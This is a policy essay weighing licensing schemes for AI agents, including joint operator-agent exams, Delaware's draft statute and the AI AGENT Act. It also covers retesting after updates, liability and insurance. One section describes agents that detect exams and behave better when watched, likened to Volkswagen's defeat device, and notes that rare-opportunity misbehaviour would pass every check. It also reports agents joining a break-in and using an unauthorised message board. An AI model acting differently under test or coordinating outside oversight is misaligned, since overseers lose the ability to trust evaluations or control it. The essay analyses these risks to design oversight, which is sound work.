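Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes licensing only agents that take actions such as spending money, signing contracts or moving assets. The licensing authority would work like the card company Visa. It would verify that the owner is a real person, link the agent's licence to them and revoke it if they used the agent for fraud. An airline would have to check the licence before selling the agent a ticket. The owner would bear the loss if the agent booked the wrong flight, but if somebody hacked the agent, the authority would shut it down and deal with the fraud. A company with 100,000 agents would tie the riskier ones to a corporate licence instead of licensing each one separately.

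Bovell's licence verifies the owner's identity but not their ability to supervise an agent, so it is closer to a register than to a joint certificate for a dog and its handler. It improves on a plain register by requiring sellers to turn away unlicensed agents.

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal written when GPT-4o was a leading model, would require anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system to study safety and ethics online and pass an exam. The study and exam together would take between five and twelve hours. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would check that AI companies refused access to people without a licence. One licence would cover every advanced system and would be permanent, unless new models made the training out of date.

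The comparison with driving makes this proposal look more rigorous than it is. A British learner typically needs three to six months and has to drive a car with an examiner beside them. Under the AI version, somebody could qualify without ever supervising an agent. The course might discourage misuse, but passing it would be little evidence that the office manager at the joinery firm would notice a weak bracket.

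An article in Time magazine uses the American military as its model, because the military regulates its technology, the people who use it and the units they belong to. For example, each pilot must qualify individually, and an aircraft carrier and its air wing must also qualify together in a joint demonstration. Some decisions also require a second person. An officer with authority to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types.

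The article proposes similar qualifications for people and organisations that use powerful AI. The carrier exercise jointly tests a whole group at work, rather than just one handler and one dog. But the article does not say what an equivalent exam for AI would contain, and it acknowledges that the military is unusually able to enforce such rules.

### The bills in Delaware and Washington

Delaware's plan for companies managed by AI agents comes closest to a joint licence among these bills. The draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) pairs each agent with a single owner. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature.

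The owner, which would have to be a company or similar body, would apply separately for each trial use. It would have to show that it had enough money, explain how it would stop the agent in an emergency, and swear that it could shut the agent down. If the state approved, the owner would get a registration number and up to 24 months for the trial. Before dealing with anyone, the AI-run company would have to disclose the owner's name and contact details, the registration number and the trial's end date. The state could dissolve the AI-run company for going beyond the approved purpose.

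The Delaware draft lacks only an exam. Instead, a committee would decide, normally within 30 days, whether the application showed an "adequate understanding" of the project and a sufficient plan for monitoring and ending it. Outsiders would have trouble checking that judgement because the draft exempts many of the records from the state's freedom of information law.

The draft also protects the owner more than a joint licence should. According to Fortune (2026), the owner is liable for the company's debts only if it fails to fund the company adequately or uses it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. If a company with $50,000 caused $400,000 of harm, and the state had accepted $50,000 as adequate, the victims would be $350,000 short even though they knew who owned the company.

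One clause worth copying presumes that the company knows any fact its agent holds or can derive. A photography studio organised in this way would find it hard to claim it didn't know about an earlier deletion on the grounds that nobody had read the log.

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require the largest online platforms to accept agents that their customers choose. Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is pending in a Senate committee.

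The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require an agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove the provider from the register if the agent breaks the rules. Anyone who runs an agent for their own use also counts as a provider. The user's permission must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, during which an agent that changes every two months could go through three versions.

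CyberScoop reports that the bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft's registration clause requires only the provider to register. Tech Policy Press points out that the bill relies on some things that do not exist yet, such as agents that can reliably tell what is in a particular customer's interest. A separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

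### What a joint licence would contain

A licence modelled on the dog certificates would combine Delaware's paperwork with an exam. For the joinery firm's purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Part of the licence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named parties | The firm, the office manager, a deputy, the agent's software version and its developer |
| Permitted tasks | Ordering shelving materials from four suppliers, up to $300 an order without approval and $2,000 with it; substitutes for load-bearing parts always need approval |
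| Joint test | A blind test of the agent with each supervisor |
| Expiry | After 12 months |
| Events that suspend it | A material update, wider permissions, or a credible report of a dangerous fault |
| Events that void it | A different operator or agent, a failed retest, or falsified records |

If the office manager is ill, a named deputy can supervise the agent the same day. This avoids the main ongoing drawback of certifying dog teams.

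The list of tasks follows *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control an agent's access to online accounts. They argue that permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them, and that the rules should be stricter for actions that are irreversible or could harm other people. They also separate the certificate, which shows that the agent is fit for a task, from authorisation by the user, who can still forbid the task or withdraw permission at any time. A joint licence would therefore set an upper limit on what the firm could allow the agent to do, and the firm could set a stricter one.

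For the joint test, an examiner could give the agent 120 invented job lists and replace 12 of its orders with bad ones, such as a bracket that is too weak. Neither the manager nor the person running the session would know which orders had been replaced. The session would take about two hours, long enough for the manager's attention to slip. If passing required catching ten of the 12, a manager who usually catches 90% of bad orders would pass about 89% of the time, compared with about 8% for one who usually catches 60%.

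A manager who knows she is sitting an exam will probably check orders more carefully than usual. The firm could also plant one bad order a week in her ordinary work and have software cancel it if she approves it. That would give about 50 results a year without a special session. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### Seventy-two tests a year

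Suppose three firms each use the same four agents, which makes 12 pairs of operator and agent. If each agent gets six updates a year and every update voids the licence, the examiners must run 72 joint tests a year (3 × 4 × 6). If they approve agents and operators separately, they need 24 agent tests (4 × 6) and one test for each operator, or 27 in all.

The gap widens quickly with more firms and agents:

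| Tests needed in a year | 3 firms, 4 agents | 100 firms, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair after every update | 72 | 6,000 |
| Every agent after every update, and every operator once | 27 | 160 |
| Every agent after every update, and every pair once | 36 | 1,060 |

These totals assume that every firm uses every agent. If each of the 100 firms used only two, the first row would have 1,200 joint tests instead of 6,000.

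A laboratory can run a system test overnight without anyone present, but a joint test takes up a supervisor's time. If each joint test takes two hours, a firm with four agents would need 48 hours a year for them under the strictest rule, and eight hours if it tested each pair once. The schedule in the last row is probably the most sensible for agents that need a joint test. It checks the software for faults after every update and examines the supervisor as often as dog handlers are examined.

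### Identical copies and constant updates

Copies of an AI agent start out the same, so licensing each copy separately would waste a lot of effort. If the three firms each ran 50 copies of all four agents, the 72 tests would become 3,600. A type rating, like the one that qualifies a pilot to fly any aircraft of a given type, would avoid most of the extra tests.

However, the copies have to stay the same as the one that passed. An agent that stores memories of its work or rewrites its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could, may soon behave differently. Examiners could exclude such agents from type ratings or require the operator to restore the approved instructions regularly.

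Updates are harder to deal with. If every update suspended the licence, the joinery firm would have to order by hand until the next exam, which would give it a reason to postpone updates, including those that fix security holes. Retesting the pair only after a material change would reduce this problem, but small changes in software can have large effects.

An independent laboratory could check whether a change was material by running the old and new versions through the same 2,000 job lists. If the new version made no new kinds of mistake, the licence would continue. If it started ordering the right brackets in the wrong quantities, the manager would have to show that she could spot this before the licence continued. The comparison would miss mistakes that didn't occur on the 2,000 lists, so a harmful order in real use should also trigger a retest. Zhang and Xu similarly recommend combining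 periodic reviews with extra ones after a serious failure or a newly discovered weakness.

### When one fault affects thousands of firms

AI systems can fail together, whereas one dog missing a bomb doesn't make other dogs miss one. Wood lists this first among the differences between AI systems and animals. According to an investigation by the evaluator METR, cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents took part in the attack in the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board.

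Agents that never communicate can also fail at the same time. Suppose 5,000 firms use the same purchasing agent and a supplier redesigns its website. Every copy of the agent misreads the new page and orders ten boxes of screws instead of one. Each manager sees a slightly large order and may well approve it, while the supplier runs out of screws for its other customers.

Wood proposes tying AI systems to their handlers much more closely than dogs are tied to theirs. Closer ties would help if one person could see the whole problem, but each of the 5,000 managers sees only her own order. It would be more useful to let the regulator suspend a version everywhere at once and to require developers to release updates in stages. If only 1% of firms got the new version in the first week, a fault would affect 50 firms that week instead of 5,000. Agents that work as a team should also take their exam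 as a team, as the carrier and its air wing do.

### One supervisor and 100,000 agents

A British handler may belong to at most two explosives-dog teams, but a company could run thousands of AI agents with a few supervisors. Bovell's corporate licence would reduce the paperwork, but it would not show that anyone is paying attention to the agents.

A licence could limit the number of agents per supervisor, but the right limit depends on how often each agent needs a decision. If each decision takes three minutes and each agent needs two an hour, one person can supervise at most ten agents. If each agent needs only one decision in an eight-hour day, that person can supervise 160. A company with 100,000 agents would need 10,000 supervisors in the first case and 625 in the second. A limit on decisions per hour would be better, and it could be set by testing the rate at which supervisors start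 to miss planted mistakes.

A company could meet a limit based on decisions by telling its agents to ask for approval less often, so the licence would have to list the actions that always need approval, such as substituting load-bearing parts.

Even one agent can act faster than a person can follow. Suppose the purchasing agent malfunctions and places a $300 order every two seconds. If the office manager stops it after a minute, it will have placed 30 orders worth $9,000. Wood suggests that a handler's gut feeling is useful when there is no time to read explanations. Gut feeling may be quick enough for a soldier deciding whether to launch a system, but not for stopping orders two seconds apart. An automatic spending limit of $1,000 a day would work better.

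At this speed, the supervisor's job is mostly to set limits beforehand and check the work afterwards, so the joint test should include both. The examiner could ask the supervisor to set up the agent for a new job, then plant a fault and see how much damage it does before the limits stop it.

### An agent that behaves better in the exam

An AI agent may recognise an exam and behave more carefully than usual. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers intended this, but an AI agent might learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. Agents can also behave differently in a test simply because the setting is different, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in.

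Dogs can also learn to recognize a test, though the problem is milder. A dog may learn that people with clipboards mean hidden explosives, and examiners can counter this by changing the people and places. An agent that has read thousands of descriptions of AI tests may be much harder to fool.

The best safeguard against an agent that behaves better when tested is to make the test indistinguishable from work. Examiners could reuse the firm's old job lists, plant faults on unannounced days and compare the agent's behaviour in the exam with its logs from ordinary weeks. If it asked for approval of 30% of substitutions in the exam but only 5% in similar cases at work, the exam result would not be evidence of how it normally behaves. This comparison can expose such an agent, but only if the bad behaviour is common enough to appear in the logs. Neither a joint licence nor any other approval that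 relies on testing behaviour can reliably catch an agent that waits for one rare opportunity, because it could pass every check.

### Three cheaper ways to reduce the risk

The strongest argument for testing the system alone is that human supervision may add very little. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. If software supervises better than people, examiners should spend their time on the software, because a laboratory can test it on a million cases and each improvement reaches every user.

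A developer could answer the usual objection, that operators change the agent's permissions after approval, by building in limits that operators can't widen. At the joinery firm, an agent that never substitutes a load-bearing part without approval from a second program would be safer than a licensed manager with a phone. Such limits work less well when the operator's instructions are the problem, or when the order alone doesn't reveal a mistake. For example, only someone at the firm may know that the customer plans to keep a fish tank on the shelf.

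Governments could also regulate developers as companies, which California and New York already do to some extent. This would take fewer staff because there are far fewer developers than operators. Giving a million operators a two-hour exam every year would take two million hours, or more than 1,000 full-time examiners. With 200 inspectors, a government could assign 20 to each of the ten largest developers all year. They could check things no exam of an agent covers, such as whether anyone monitors internal tests or has the authority to stop them. OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face break-in were largely of this kind. But inspectors at one developer would miss whatever an agent like MJ Rathbun did using other companies' models.

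The third alternative is liability and insurance. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has good reason to find out which agents and operators cause harm. It can also raise a premium within weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to change an exam.

Insurers would also work out where exams are worth their cost. Suppose one firm in 1,000 has a serious accident each year, and a $500 joint exam halves the risk. If an accident costs $200,000, the exam saves an average of $100 a year, which is less than it costs. If an accident costs $5 million, the exam saves an average of $2,500 a year. An insurer could require the exam only in the second case.

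Requiring insurance works only if victims can find the operator, courts know who is liable, and someone is willing to sell the insurance. The insurance requirement for XL Bully dogs collapsed when the only insurer withdrew. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act would leave liability unresolved. For example, the bill does not specify who pays if a customer asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than the customer expected. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says only that the FTC would develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

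### Whether licences would keep small firms out

Licences tend to favour large companies because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If a joint licence cost $3,000 a year in fees and lost time, that would be $500 per employee for a joinery firm of six people and 50 cents per employee for a company of 6,000. The large company could also afford lawyers to argue that its updates were not material.

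*The AI Driver's Licence* acknowledges that its scheme might deepen existing monopolies, and that expensive rules could push users to a black market or to services abroad. It also mentions that some places license florists, which restricts competition more than it protects anyone. Time expects qualifications to create barriers for some users and make the field less diverse.

A dominant company could do more damage if it ran the exams itself. Zhang and Xu warn that an online platform could use safety requirements to make rival agents more expensive and protect its own. They prefer independent certifiers under public oversight in such cases. The draft AI AGENT Act similarly bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or large platform.

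Certification can also help newcomers, and a small developer might welcome an exam if passing it gives a right to enter the market. At present, a platform can block an agent it dislikes. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, it could not refuse a certified agent merely because the agent is automated. In their simulations, agent makers invested a little under half of the ideal amount when platforms could exclude them at will, and over 90% of it when certification guaranteed access. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate their argument, so these figures are not forecasts.

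The joinery firm gets no such benefit, since it only wants to buy brackets. A government could help firms like it by exempting agents with low spending limits and charging small businesses lower fees. Otherwise the firm might go back to ordering by hand while its larger competitors kept their agents.

### Whether the named operator becomes a scapegoat

Naming the office manager on a licence makes her easy to blame. Bovell observes that AI companies already tend to push liability onto the businesses that use their models. After an accident, a developer could say that a licensed supervisor had approved the order, even if the developer's own update had caused the mistake and she had two seconds to notice it.

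Wood's account could make this worse if a government adopted only its claim that handlers are responsible for what their systems do. Wood also wants handlers to be present during training, free to refuse to use the system and involved in repairs. It would be unfair to hold the office manager responsible in the same way, because she has none of these advantages. She did not see how the developer trained the model, and her employer may expect her to keep the agent running.

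Zhang and Xu suggest dividing responsibility more fairly, by assigning it to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The agent's provider would be responsible for the agent's actions outside its permitted tasks, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. A certifier would be liable for a grossly negligent or corrupt review.

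A joint licence could divide liability between the developer and the firm, and name the firm, not the manager supervising the agent, as the party that pays for supervision failures. It should also protect the manager from dismissal for stopping the agent. The log would have to record what she saw and how long she had to decide. For example, if a customer's arm were injured after a load-bearing part skipped approval, the developer would pay if an update had removed the approval step, and the firm would pay if it had switched the step off to save time.
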